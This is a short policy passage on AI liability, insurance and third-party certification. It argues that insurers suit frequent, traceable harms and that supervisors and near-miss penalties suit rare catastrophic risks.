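Insurance and liability work best for harms that are frequent, easy to trace and small enough to compensate. For example, if a company's chatbot gives customers wrong information about refunds, the customers know what they lost, a court can award it, and an insurer can compare this year's claims with last year's. An insurer that chooses a lenient assessor will soon notice the extra claims. For these harms, it would probably be better for insurers to select and pay the assessor than for the developer to do so.

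To prevent rare catastrophes, governments should rely mainly on supervisors who repeat certifiers' tests and inspect their evidence before anything goes wrong. A certifier should face penalties for ignoring evidence or misreporting a test, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Damages also help, but a certifier that can pay only $30 million loses the same amount whether the judgment is $100 million or $10 trillion.

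Penalties for near misses can make liability more useful for these risks. Weil has argued that courts should award punitive damages after a near miss, in proportion to the catastrophe that a lab's conduct almost caused. Similarly, if a certified lab's containment failed and only luck prevented serious harm, a regulator could reopen the certifier's file and suspend the certifier if it had overlooked obvious evidence.
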